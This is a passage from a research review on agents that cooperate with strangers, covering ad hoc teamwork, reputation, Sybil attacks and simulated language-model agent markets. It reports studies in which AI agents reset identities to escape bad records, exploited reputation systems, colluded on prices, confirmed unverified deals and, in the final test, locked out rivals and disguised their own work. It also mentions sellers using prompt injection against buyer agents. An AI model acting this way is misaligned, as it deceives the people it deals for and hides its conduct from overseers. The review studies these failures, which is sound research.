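Rahman and colleagues trained the learner in three games with at most three agents per team, then tested it with up to five. The games were level-based foraging, Wolfpack and FortAttack. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters have to surround their prey, and a hunter that approaches it alone receives a penalty. In FortAttack, the learner helps defend a fort against attackers. An agent that left could return later, with its type redrawn from the set used in training.

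| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based policy learning (better of two versions) | 2.40 | 37.6 | 16.8 |
| Graph network with predicted actions as an extra input | 1.80 | 30.9 | 8.1 |
| Standard Q-learning, with placeholders for missing agents | 1.41 | 20.6 | −3.5 |
| Agent trained jointly with its own team (MADDPG) | 0.91 | 19.2 | −4.8 |

The method in the second row also predicted its teammates' actions but had to learn how to use the predictions. Its lower scores suggest that much of the advantage comes from the averaging step.

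In FortAttack, the learner also seems to have learned from watching other defenders. Early in training, it rarely shot an attacker, so it had little direct experience of the benefit. But it used the same network to value the actions of every pair of agents, so a teammate's successful shot also raised its estimate of what its own shots were worth. Over the course of training, the value it placed on a defender shooting an attacker within range correlated with its total payoff at 0.85. Methods that didn't estimate a joint value for the agents' actions didn't learn that such situations were good for the team.

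FortAttack also shows that the method can include enemies. The method gives attackers vectors and predicts their actions, as it does for every other agent, and the learner came to place a lower value on being within their range. However, the learner had met these kinds of attackers in training, and they didn't pretend to be defenders.

### When teammates are out of sight

When the learner sees only part of the environment, it may be unable to tell whether a missing teammate has left or is just out of view. Rahman and colleagues extended the method to this case in 2023 and compared several ways of representing the learner's belief. An autoencoder compresses the learner's history into vectors, and a variational autoencoder produces a probability distribution over such vectors. A particle filter keeps a set of guesses, each covering who is present, what each agent is like and what it just did.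 It gives more weight to guesses that fit the latest observation.

One test game was a navigation task in which two agents have to occupy two distant destinations at the same time. The learner loses 0.2 if it reaches one destination while the other is empty, and it usually can't see the other one. The table gives average payoffs with teammates that had not appeared in training.

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | Navigation |
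|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.76 | 23.8 | 0.24 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.80 | 23.3 | 0.17 |
| Original method, treating what it sees as the whole state | 0.77 | 21.3 | 0.07 |
| Particle filter with ten guesses | 0.61 | 18.1 | 0.02 |
| PPO, with no model of teammates | 0.03 | 18.4 | −0.24 |

PPO had done reasonably well with teammates from training, so its low scores here suggest that modelling teammates matters most when they are unfamiliar. The particle filters were best at tracking which unseen teammates were present but worst at predicting what teammates would do. Their low payoffs suggest that knowing who is present helps little unless the agent also knows how they will act.

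These methods were trained with access to the full state and the teammates' actions, which may not be available with real strangers. *RecBayes* (2025) presents a method that needs neither, even in training, and is designed for much larger environments. But its agent joins a team that already exists, so the method doesn't address turnover.

### Several learners among strangers

Several of a company's robots might work in a warehouse alongside robots from other manufacturers. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) studied this situation, in which N learning agents join a varying number of strangers. They used a simple game to show that using copies of a good single agent isn't always enough.

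Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Strangers choose 1 a third of the time. A single learner with two strangers wins with probability 4/9 whatever it does. Two learners with one stranger also win with probability 4/9 if both use the best shared policy, which is to choose 1 a third of the time. But if one learner always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0, the team wins with probability 2/3, because it wins whenever the stranger chooses 0.

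The method, POAM, extends LIAM, the partner-modelling method described earlier, to several learners that share networks. The network that estimates future payoffs also learns from the strangers' experience, which helps early in training, when the strangers are more competent than the learners.

Wang and colleagues tested POAM in a predator-prey game and in four StarCraft battles against computer-controlled enemies. The strangers came from teams trained with five standard algorithms. POAM reached higher final payoffs than the alternatives in the predator-prey game and in the battles of three against five and five against six. In the battles of eight against nine and ten against eleven, a version of POAM without teammate modelling learned more slowly but eventually did about as well.

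Both versions did worse with teammates from new training runs than with familiar ones. POAM still had a clear advantage in the same three tasks and a smaller one in the two largest battles.

### Dividing the credit

When several learners share a payoff with strangers, it is hard to tell how much each agent contributed. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's payoff. It gives each agent its average contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. Suppose agent A can earn 4 alone, agent B can earn 2 alone, and together they earn 10. A contributes 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 6. B gets the remaining 4.

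Computing the Shapley value directly would mean evaluating every possible subgroup of agents. Wang and colleagues' Shapley Machines instead train the agents' value estimates to satisfy the rules that define the Shapley value. One rule, efficiency, requires the agents' shares to add up to the team's payoff. To enforce it, the method adjusts each learner's reward for what the other agents' estimates already account for. The method also combines as many payoff estimates as there are possible subgroups, each covering a different number of future steps. A related method, the Banzhaf Machine, leaves out the efficiency rule.

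Wang and colleagues added these changes to POAM and tested it in similar tasks. When the strangers came from new runs of familiar algorithms, the Shapley version did better than POAM in every task except the battle of ten against eleven. When the strangers were trained by unfamiliar algorithms, the Banzhaf version usually matched or beat the Shapley version. Requiring the shares to add up may therefore help with new conventions but not with new kinds of teammate. Each method had only five training runs, and the uncertainty was wide.

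The link between subgroups and planning steps is also less well established than the Shapley value itself. Wang and colleagues chose which subgroup corresponds to which number of steps, and other numbers of steps could work better in two of the tasks. Large teams have more subgroups than an episode has steps, so the researchers had to cap the number in the two largest battles.

### What these methods assume about newcomers

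| Method | Who can come and go | Assumption about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighting planners | Known agents leave and return | Their capabilities and goals are known |
| Graph-based policy learning | Agents arrive and leave at any step | Teammates are collaborative, and nobody changes type during a stay |
| POAM and the Shapley Machine | The team changes only between episodes | Strangers share the team's reward and aren't hostile |

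POAM depends more directly on co-players' goodwill than graph-based policy learning does, because it learns partly from the strangers' experience of a shared reward. Graph-based policy learning predicts behaviour and estimates the learner's own payoff, so in principle it could learn to avoid a hostile co-player, as it did with the attackers in FortAttack. But it would have to meet such co-players in training and be able to recognise them from their behaviour.

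A trading market would also expose a weakness in how graph-based policy learning handles departures. A buyer using this method starts a new vector for each arrival, so it would treat a returning seller as a stranger. In the better of the two earlier markets, a first deal with an unknown seller is worth +0.5 on average, so the buyer would trade with every arrival. A hostile seller could repeatedly cheat, leave and come back, and the buyer would lose an average of 2.5 on each deal with that seller.

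In Rahman and colleagues' games, forgetting a departed agent did no harm, because the agent returned with a newly drawn type. In a market, a buyer should keep its vector for a departed seller and reuse it when the seller returns. This protects the buyer only if it can recognise the seller, so it fails if the seller returns under a new name.

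## How can an agent decide whether to trust a newcomer?

Remembering past sellers protects a buyer only if the buyer meets them again. Suppose honest trade earns each trader 2 a round, a trader gains an extra 3 in any round when it cheats, and a payoff one round later is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now. If the whole market permanently refused to deal with a cheater, the cheater would lose 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 18, far more than the 3 it gained. But if only the victim refuses, and the market pairs each trader at random with one of n others each round, the cheater loses a trade in one round out of n on average. Its total loss is then 18/n, which exceeds 3 only if n is below six.

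### Punishment by strangers

In a larger market, other traders have to do some of the punishing. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) proved that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. A trader that meets a cheat starts cheating everyone it meets, its victims do the same, and cooperation gradually collapses. The prospect of this collapse deters cheating. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) found that this contagious punishment doesn't require excessive patience and can survive a small amount of noise.

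Friedman and Resnick (2001) point out in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that the noise must be smaller in a larger population. In a market of 10,000 traders who each make a mistake once in 1,000 rounds, about ten mistakes happen every round, so the punishment would hardly ever stop.

With a shared record, a community can punish only the cheat. Kandori also shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates systematically. The updates have to take account of why a member refused to cooperate, because otherwise members who refuse in order to punish a cheat would look like cheats themselves.

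Under a simple rule from Friedman and Resnick, players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last round, and defect against anyone who broke it. If players can't change their names but make mistakes with a small probability ε, the average payoff is at least 1 − 2ε, where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation.

### What free names cost

Under this rule, traders welcome newcomers, so a cheat can escape punishment by taking a new name if names are free. The market could make every trader with a new name wait before trading. The table uses the payoffs from the start of this section.

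| Waiting rounds | Gain from cheating once | Cost of the wait to a returning cheat | Cost of the wait to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.42 | 3.80 |

It takes two waiting rounds to deter cheating. An established trader that stays honest earns a discounted total of 20. A trader that cheats at every opportunity and then returns under a new name earns 26.3 with one waiting round and 18.5 with two.

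Honest newcomers have to wait too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. To deter a cheat, the wait must make it lose at least 3. An honest newcomer faces the same wait one round sooner, so it loses at least 3/0.9 = 3.33. The market could reduce the newcomer's loss to this minimum by imposing the second waiting round at random, about three-quarters of the time.

Friedman and Resnick proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In their model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma, can change names for free and sometimes make mistakes. Each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. In a large population, no equilibrium can give an average payoff significantly above 1 − α/(2 − α). If a tenth of the players leave each round, the loss is about 5%.

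The most efficient arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. This wastes less than having newcomers start with small deals, because the established players gain part of what the newcomers lose. Friedman and Resnick mention online trading of cards for the game Magic, in which a trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope for one in return.

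### A good record as a temptation

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat reputation as capital that attracts more or less business depending on the agent's rating and the length of the record behind it. More business gives the agent more to lose by cheating, but it also increases what the agent can take from a single deal. In the waiting example, a trader loses only 18 even if it is permanently excluded. If other traders entrusted it with a deal where cheating gained 30, no waiting period would deter it. The patient cheat described earlier relies on being trusted with deals like this.

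The model implies that an agent should keep what a stranger could gain by cheating below the total the stranger would lose in future business, the cost of re-establishing itself and any deposit. For a newcomer with nothing invested in its name, that total may be close to zero. The rule assumes that the stranger wants to make money. Friedman and Resnick consider players who enjoy causing harm, and such players may cheat even at a loss.

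The problem already affects markets for AI agents. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registries for agents' identities and reputations. Anyone can see an agent's record, but the owner may be able to abandon a bad record cheaply and register the agent again under a new identity.

### One owner, many names

An owner can also hold several names at once. With a two-round wait, an owner with three names could cheat every round by using one while the other two wait. Dues paid in money limit this better than waiting does, because the owner has to pay for every name. The owner could also use its names to give one another good ratings.

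Using many false identities in this way is called a Sybil attack. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed how hard it is for computers on a network to prevent one without a central authority. Suppose each identity has to solve a puzzle that keeps a basic computer busy for a minute. Douceur identified several problems:

- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of a basic machine can pass as 50 participants.
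- If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass them one after another and collect as many identities as it likes. All the tests must therefore run at once, which is impractical in an open environment where newcomers keep arriving.
- If five accepted members can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker with five accepted identities can vouch for any number of others.
- If honest members run their tests at different times, even a basic machine can exploit the vouching rule. With 100 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, it can obtain 20 identities by passing the tests of five members at a time under a different name.

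Douceur concluded that a large network needs some authority to certify that different identities belong to different participants. The authority may be implicit, as when a system relies on whoever allocates internet addresses.

### Would language-model sellers reset their identities?

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, studied a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by the language model GPT-4o. An honest sale of a high-quality product earned the seller 4, while selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned 6. They told sellers to maximise profit and allowed them to advertise any quality, but didn't tell them to cheat. Each of the five runs lasted ten rounds.

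To measure intent, the researchers interviewed every seller in every round. Each question described a weakness in the reputation system and offered two options, only one of which exploited it. The interviews didn't enter the sellers' memory.

| Weakness described in the question | Answers choosing to exploit it |
|---|---|
| The market is about to close | 100% |
| A seller can reset a bad identity | 63.4% |
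| Buyers know nothing about new sellers | 43.4% |
| Low prices can buy a good reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Bad ratings appear after a delay | 16.2% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit reputation systems autonomously. Nobody told the sellers to do so, but the questions suggested it. The identity question also included the premise that the seller had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not this was true, and that a reset would clear them. The 63.4% therefore comes from answers to a leading, partly hypothetical question, and doesn't measure how often sellers would think of resetting their identities on their own.

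In the market itself, sellers reset their identities 10.6 times per run, out of 100 decisions. This is better evidence, but the sellers didn't have to invent resetting because it was on their list of possible actions. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, since resets became available only after a certain round and not every seller had a bad record to escape.

The buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale, so ratings affected neither prices nor sales. Sellers were told that a better rating might attract buyers, but a reset brought no extra profit. The simulation therefore shows that GPT-4o will sometimes discard a bad reputation when offered the chance, but it can't show whether the threat of losing business would have kept it honest.

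### Spotting coordinated fakes

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested whether language-model buyers could cope with a Sybil attack. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 steps. One dishonest owner controlled some of the sellers, which advertised poor cars as better ones in different writing styles. When the share of positive votes for one of these sellers fell below 30%, the owner replaced it with a new identity that started at 80%. The researchers programmed this scheme, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would think of it.

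Buyers run by three commercial models were fairly good at avoiding fake sellers. When one owner controlled three of the twelve sellers, its fakes took less than 5% of revenue. When it controlled nine, or three-quarters of the sellers, they took 10% to 17%. But bids also fell from about ten per step to six, and honest sellers lost business because buyers had become suspicious.

The researchers then told buyers to compare each car's price with its claimed quality, check the seller's reputation and consider their own past purchases. With six fake sellers, these instructions reduced those sellers' share of revenue by about 30%.

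Karten and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small, nine-billion-parameter model, adding more fake sellers as it improved. It detected 92% of the fakes, up from 88% before training, and still bought from honest sellers. The improvement is modest, and each set-up in the main experiment had only three runs. The fake sellers also didn't learn in response, and the researchers say they haven't tested the trained model in markets where other agents keep adapting.

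### What a remedy proves about a stranger

An agent may not need to recognise a cheat if the market can give it some other assurance.

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Who is responsible for the stranger's conduct | An issuer that can detect duplicate applications |
| Deposit | Cheating will cost the stranger a known amount | Someone to hold the money and settle disputes |
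| Mediation | Both sides will deliver in this exchange | A mediator that controls the exchange |
| Contract | A breach carries an agreed penalty | Someone who can make the stranger pay |

None of these reveals the stranger's motive, but the last three can make a deal safe even if the motive is bad.

**Verified identity.** *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a central register that would give each agent a permanent cryptographic identifier and record the person or company that owns it, as well as doing the same for any agents it helped to create. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests adding verifiable credentials, the digital equivalent of licences and certificates. A cryptographic key can prove that the same party has returned, but not that the party has no other keys. Linking agents to their owners makes a bad record hard to escape, but a first-time cheat will still have a clean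 record.

**Deposits.** A deposit can protect a buyer in its first deal with a stranger, and a seller who cheats can't avoid losing it by changing names. In a second version of their market, Lei and colleagues let sellers stake 8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and win the stake if it was false. A seller caught cheating lost 2 on the sale instead of gaining 6. Cheating on a staked claim therefore earns less than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

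False sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and the buyers' total gains rose from 776 to 1,485. Deposits were optional, so sellers could still cheat without posting one. When the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices, false sales were almost as common with deposits available (8.0) as without them (9.8). Challenges in this market always revealed the truth, which would be hard to guarantee for a service whose quality is a matter of opinion.

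**Mediation and contracts.** In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared eight sets of rules in a simulated marketplace. Eighteen agents run by the language model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. In any trade, an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen added agents that always cheated: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150.

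| Rules added to ordinary communication | Average total payoff per honest agent over 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop partners and seek new ones | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Formal complaints | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

If both sides handed a trade to the mediator, it carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. The mediator was free to use, and agents used it for 58% of trades. Contracts were also meant to protect agents, but agents had to propose, review and sign them, and many refused because of the penalty. With contracts, agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without added rules, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

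Public reputation scores had an obvious weakness with newcomers. Every agent started with a perfect score of 1 and lost only a tenth of its current score each time it cheated, so a newcomer that cheated five times in a row still had 0.59. This can't fully explain the poor result of the market with reputation scores, because it was already behind the market with no added rules before any cheating agents arrived.

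Ng and Shen then tried to break mediation with hostile agents run by the same language model, using six versions of their instructions. The strongest attack reduced honest agents' payoff by 13.3%, to 1,350, mainly by making honest partners suspicious of each other with accusations they couldn't check and by wasting their time with bad offers. In the 50 rounds after the first hostile agents arrived, honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with each other than they did when facing the simpler cheats. The market kept working because honest agents could still trade safely through the mediator.

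Each set of rules had only one run per attack. One weak attack apparently raised honest agents' payoff by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the attackers accidentally helped trade, but the gain could also be due to chance. If so, chance could also explain the 13.3% loss and some of the differences between the rules. Mediation's 29% lead over no added rules is more convincing than its 15% lead over the runner-up, though both results need repeating. The simulated mediator was also free, made no mistakes and handled only simple goods.

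### Privacy, exclusion and central control

If every agent has to reveal its owner, other parties may be able to trace what the owner buys and who the owner deals with. Friedman and Resnick note that online support groups for people with illnesses such as AIDS couldn't function without some anonymity. Ford and Strauss (2008) reply that accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose in-person events where each person could get one lasting pseudonym.

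Friedman and Resnick describe a way to do something similar with encryption, which they explain by analogy:

1. A person seals a new pseudonym in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name.
2. An intermediary checks that this person has never had a pseudonym for the same community, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the pseudonym inside.
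3. The person opens the envelope and uses the signed pseudonym, which the intermediary has never seen.

The intermediary could still guess who is behind a pseudonym by noticing which one appears next, so people should wait a random time before using theirs. With AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the owner, who could otherwise create a new agent for every pseudonym they wanted.

Another objection is that measures to deter cheats also exclude honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a poor player values money 100 times as much as a rich one. In their prisoner's dilemma, an entry fee would have to be over 100 to stop a rich player from cheating and re-entering, but a poor player who stays for an average of ten rounds expects to earn only 10. A lower fee would let more poor players in but wouldn't stop rich players from cheating.

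Refundable deposits cost honest traders less than non-refundable dues if they make only a few deals. In the waiting example, a deposit returned after one round must be at least 3.33 to deter cheating, and tying up that money for the round costs a trader 0.33. A visitor that makes one honest deal still comes out 1.67 ahead, whereas non-refundable dues of 3.33 would leave it worse off than staying away. For a trader that stays forever, the two cost the same. Gatta and colleagues add that larger deposits make honest business more expensive and can affect how much effort an agent puts into quality.

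Most of these remedies also give a central body a lot of power. It could exclude people unfairly, sell their data or make mistakes about who cheated. Entry fees need no judge, which Friedman and Resnick consider an advantage on the internet, where many people distrust such authorities. Their pseudonym scheme still needs an authority to check that nobody obtains two pseudonyms, but it limits what that authority learns.

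Since nobody can issue identities for the whole internet, each marketplace may have to run its own identity scheme, and a cheat expelled from one marketplace could start again in another. Marketplaces could prevent this by sharing a single set of pseudonyms, but sharing them would also let marketplaces link more of an honest member's activities.

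## How do language-model agents fare with strangers and adversaries?

Unlike most of the trained agents described earlier, an agent built on a large language model can talk to a stranger. It can ask what the stranger wants, propose a convention and agree on terms before it acts, but the stranger can also use the conversation to mislead it. Since 2025, researchers have tested such agents together in mazes, markets and shared software projects.

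### Half a maze each

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on a small maze that one agent can solve alone or two can solve together. In the two-agent version, each agent gets a copy with a random half of the squares hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents must agree on each move before making it, and they have 50 turns to reach the goal. The instructions don't cover how to describe a position or who should lead.

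The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the agents' distance from the goal after their last valid move. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, and a pair that moves away from the goal can score below zero. Each model had 100 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| One agent, whole maze | Most models scored above 0.5, and half were close to perfect |
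| One agent, both half-maps | About a third of the models did significantly worse than with the whole maze |
| Two copies of one model, a half-map each | Virtually every model did worse than it had alone |

Most models could combine the half-maps on their own, so the drop in pairs came mainly from having to work through a conversation. Performance dropped especially sharply for small models distilled from larger ones, meaning trained to imitate them. Size alone doesn't explain this, because grok-3-mini, which its developer reportedly built for its size rather than distilled, did better in pairs than the larger grok-3.

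In one failed run, a grok-3 agent gave coordinates as row then column, and another copy of the model read them as column then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same in both systems, so the misunderstanding wasn't obvious at first. The two systems are equally good, as were the nine 1-point levers in the other-play game. The model had no settled convention for this task, so two copies of it could misunderstand each other as strangers might.

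### The opening message

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models, with at least 50 runs for each pairing. OpenAI's o3 and the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored an average of 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In either order, the pair did worse than two copies of o3, even though o3 could veto any bad move.

In a sample opening, o3 set out a coordinate system, gave the starting position and asked for the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols on the map meant. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its style and planned locally instead of working out the whole map.

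Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did no better with the stronger GPT-4.1, but did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from its own family. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when both agents ran on the same model.

Strong models disagreed with their partners more often than weak ones did, so disagreement wasn't always a bad sign. Grok-3-mini stayed close to its usual score with weaker partners partly because it challenged their mistakes. In one exchange, a partner wrongly rejected a move, and grok-3-mini went back over the map with it until they agreed.

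Because the opening matters, a possible remedy is relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker, cheaper one takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the scores of both weak models tested. The message couldn't have given away the route, because o3 had seen only half the maze. The later o3 joined a conversation between two weak models, the less it helped.

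The remedy depends on the strong agent sharing its partner's goal. A stranger with other aims could use the opening message to set terms that favor itself, and a weak model that readily adopts its partner's conventions might accept them.

### Groups of newer models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar comparison with newer models, all versions of Claude. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong choice, but each agent also had information that the others lacked. For example, everyone might know three good things about Ann, while each agent knows a different good thing about Bob. Bob has four good points to Ann's three, but the agents will choose him only if they share what they know and act on it.

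A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Over 400 decisions per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss because the shared facts favored the wrong choice.

Working on the same files caused different problems. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes, but these often clashed and most never became part of the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents did much work on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

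### Bargaining for colleagues

The agents in these tests all wanted the same result, but in trade each side has a reason to hold something back. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each employee had a $100 budget, and the agents bargained without checking back with them. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

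Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The two effects nearly cancel if both sides switch to Opus, so much of the benefit of a better model came at the other side's expense.

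People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice, and they rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than which model the agents ran on. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect, though an experiment with 69 people could be too small to detect a slight one.

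In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. A Claude agent chatted with each person for about five minutes, then tried to find them a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, and on average the agents put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as their users did, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

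The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users. Anthropic then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did.

In both markets, the traders worked for the same company, the stakes were small and every agent was a Claude model. The experiments show how well an agent can represent its user among mostly honest strangers, but they give little evidence of how it would deal with another developer's agent whose owner wanted to cheat.

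### Buyers that take the first offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a more commercial market. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for a meal among 300 Mexican restaurants, each with its own agent. A second set of tests replaced the restaurants with building contractors and similar services. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and several small open models. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

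A purchase satisfied the customer only if it included every dish and amenity requested, and satisfying the customer was worth twice the average price of the dishes. For example, a customer might want a dish that costs $10 on average, in a restaurant with live music. Buying the dish for $9 gains the customer $11 if the restaurant has music and loses $9 if it doesn't, so the customer's agent has good reason to ask questions before it pays.

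GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they started with the three best-matching restaurants. They did worse when they had to write their own searches, and more search results made things worse. The table shows how much customers' total gains fell when a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three.

| Model | Fall in customers' gains |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
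| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't do better as a result.

All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A dishonest seller could benefit from this without lying, by replying before its competitors. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the bias also explains part of the harm from longer lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable restaurants is more likely to receive a poor offer first.

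They also tested sellers that tried to manipulate buyers, and reported weaknesses across models. Some sellers claimed false credentials, invented good reviews or spread fear about competitors. Others used prompt injection, in which the seller disguises text as instructions to the buyer's agent. A buyer can defend itself against false reviews by giving unverified praise little weight. But even a correct estimate of the seller's motives doesn't protect the buyer from prompt injection if the agent obeys the text, because injection can change what the agent does without changing what it believes about the seller.

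Comparing offers may not help much if the sellers act together. Anthropic put three to eight Claude sellers with identical costs into a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices by watching the public listings.

### Traders under new control

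In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a second-hand market in which some agents had orders to exploit the others. They first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents using a single model. They then copied each market, assigned a model to control 20 of the traders and ran the copies for another seven days. The assigned model was the original one in some copies and a different one in others. The 20 traders kept their possessions and histories, and the other 80 continued as before.

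Each trader's record is genuine, but it describes how someone else behaved, as in the earlier example of a supplier that was honest last month and now has a new owner.

Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four OpenAI models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5). From each of three starting markets, they ran each model once with ordinary instructions, once with sales targets and deadlines, and once with orders to exploit other traders, for a total of 45 runs. They checked the agents' claims against records of who owned each item and what condition it was in, and used GPT-5 to judge failures that depended on the wording of messages, such as false claims about reputation.

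Even with ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, and every model did so more often under deadline pressure. The number of agreed deals also rose 32%, from 1,457 to 1,921, so part of the increase in double promises may reflect extra trade rather than greater carelessness.

The next table shows the share of the tested sellers' agreed deals that both sides confirmed as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller claimed.

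| Instructions | Share of deals | Average weekly earnings per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.4% | $20 |
| Exploit other traders | 33.4% | $33 |

With GPT-5.4 under orders to exploit, the share reached 55.5%. Most of the extra earnings came from goods that the sellers had never held.

If these rates applied in the trading game and all other deals went well, a buyer would average +1.23 per deal at the ordinary rate and +0.33 at the adversarial rate. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the buyer would lose an average of 0.78 per deal and should stop trading.

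A sale counted as complete only if the buyer also confirmed it, so the buyers' agents had confirmed purchases they should have questioned. Agents had already confirmed deals without the required evidence during the first 30 days, before anyone was instructed to cheat.

These figures measure how well the models carry out dishonest instructions, not how often they would decide to cheat. Each combination of market, model and instructions had only one run. The simulated platform made double selling easy because it didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Reserving items could prevent some double sales whatever the seller's motive.

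A buyer can't always detect a problem by examining only its own deal. If a seller promises one phone to two people, each conversation may look normal. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in eight runs of a simulated financial market, where ten agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 had adversarial roles. A safeguard that checked each transaction separately blocked some requests, but the manipulation became clear only when the researchers linked messages, requests and holdings across several agents.

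### Lies and false alarms

Anthropic tested more directly whether an agent can recognise a liar. The agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody had warned the agent that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could notice when one contradicted the others.

Newer Claude models did better. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose well about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. However, the scout in this test did not try to avoid detection. A patient liar would lie only about matters that no other scout could check.

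Agents can also mistake harmless co-players for enemies. In another test, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times per model for up to four hours.

The agents were only following conflicting instructions, but all the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out, shut down rival programs and disguised their own work. Each agent's hostile response gave the others better reason to think it was hostile.

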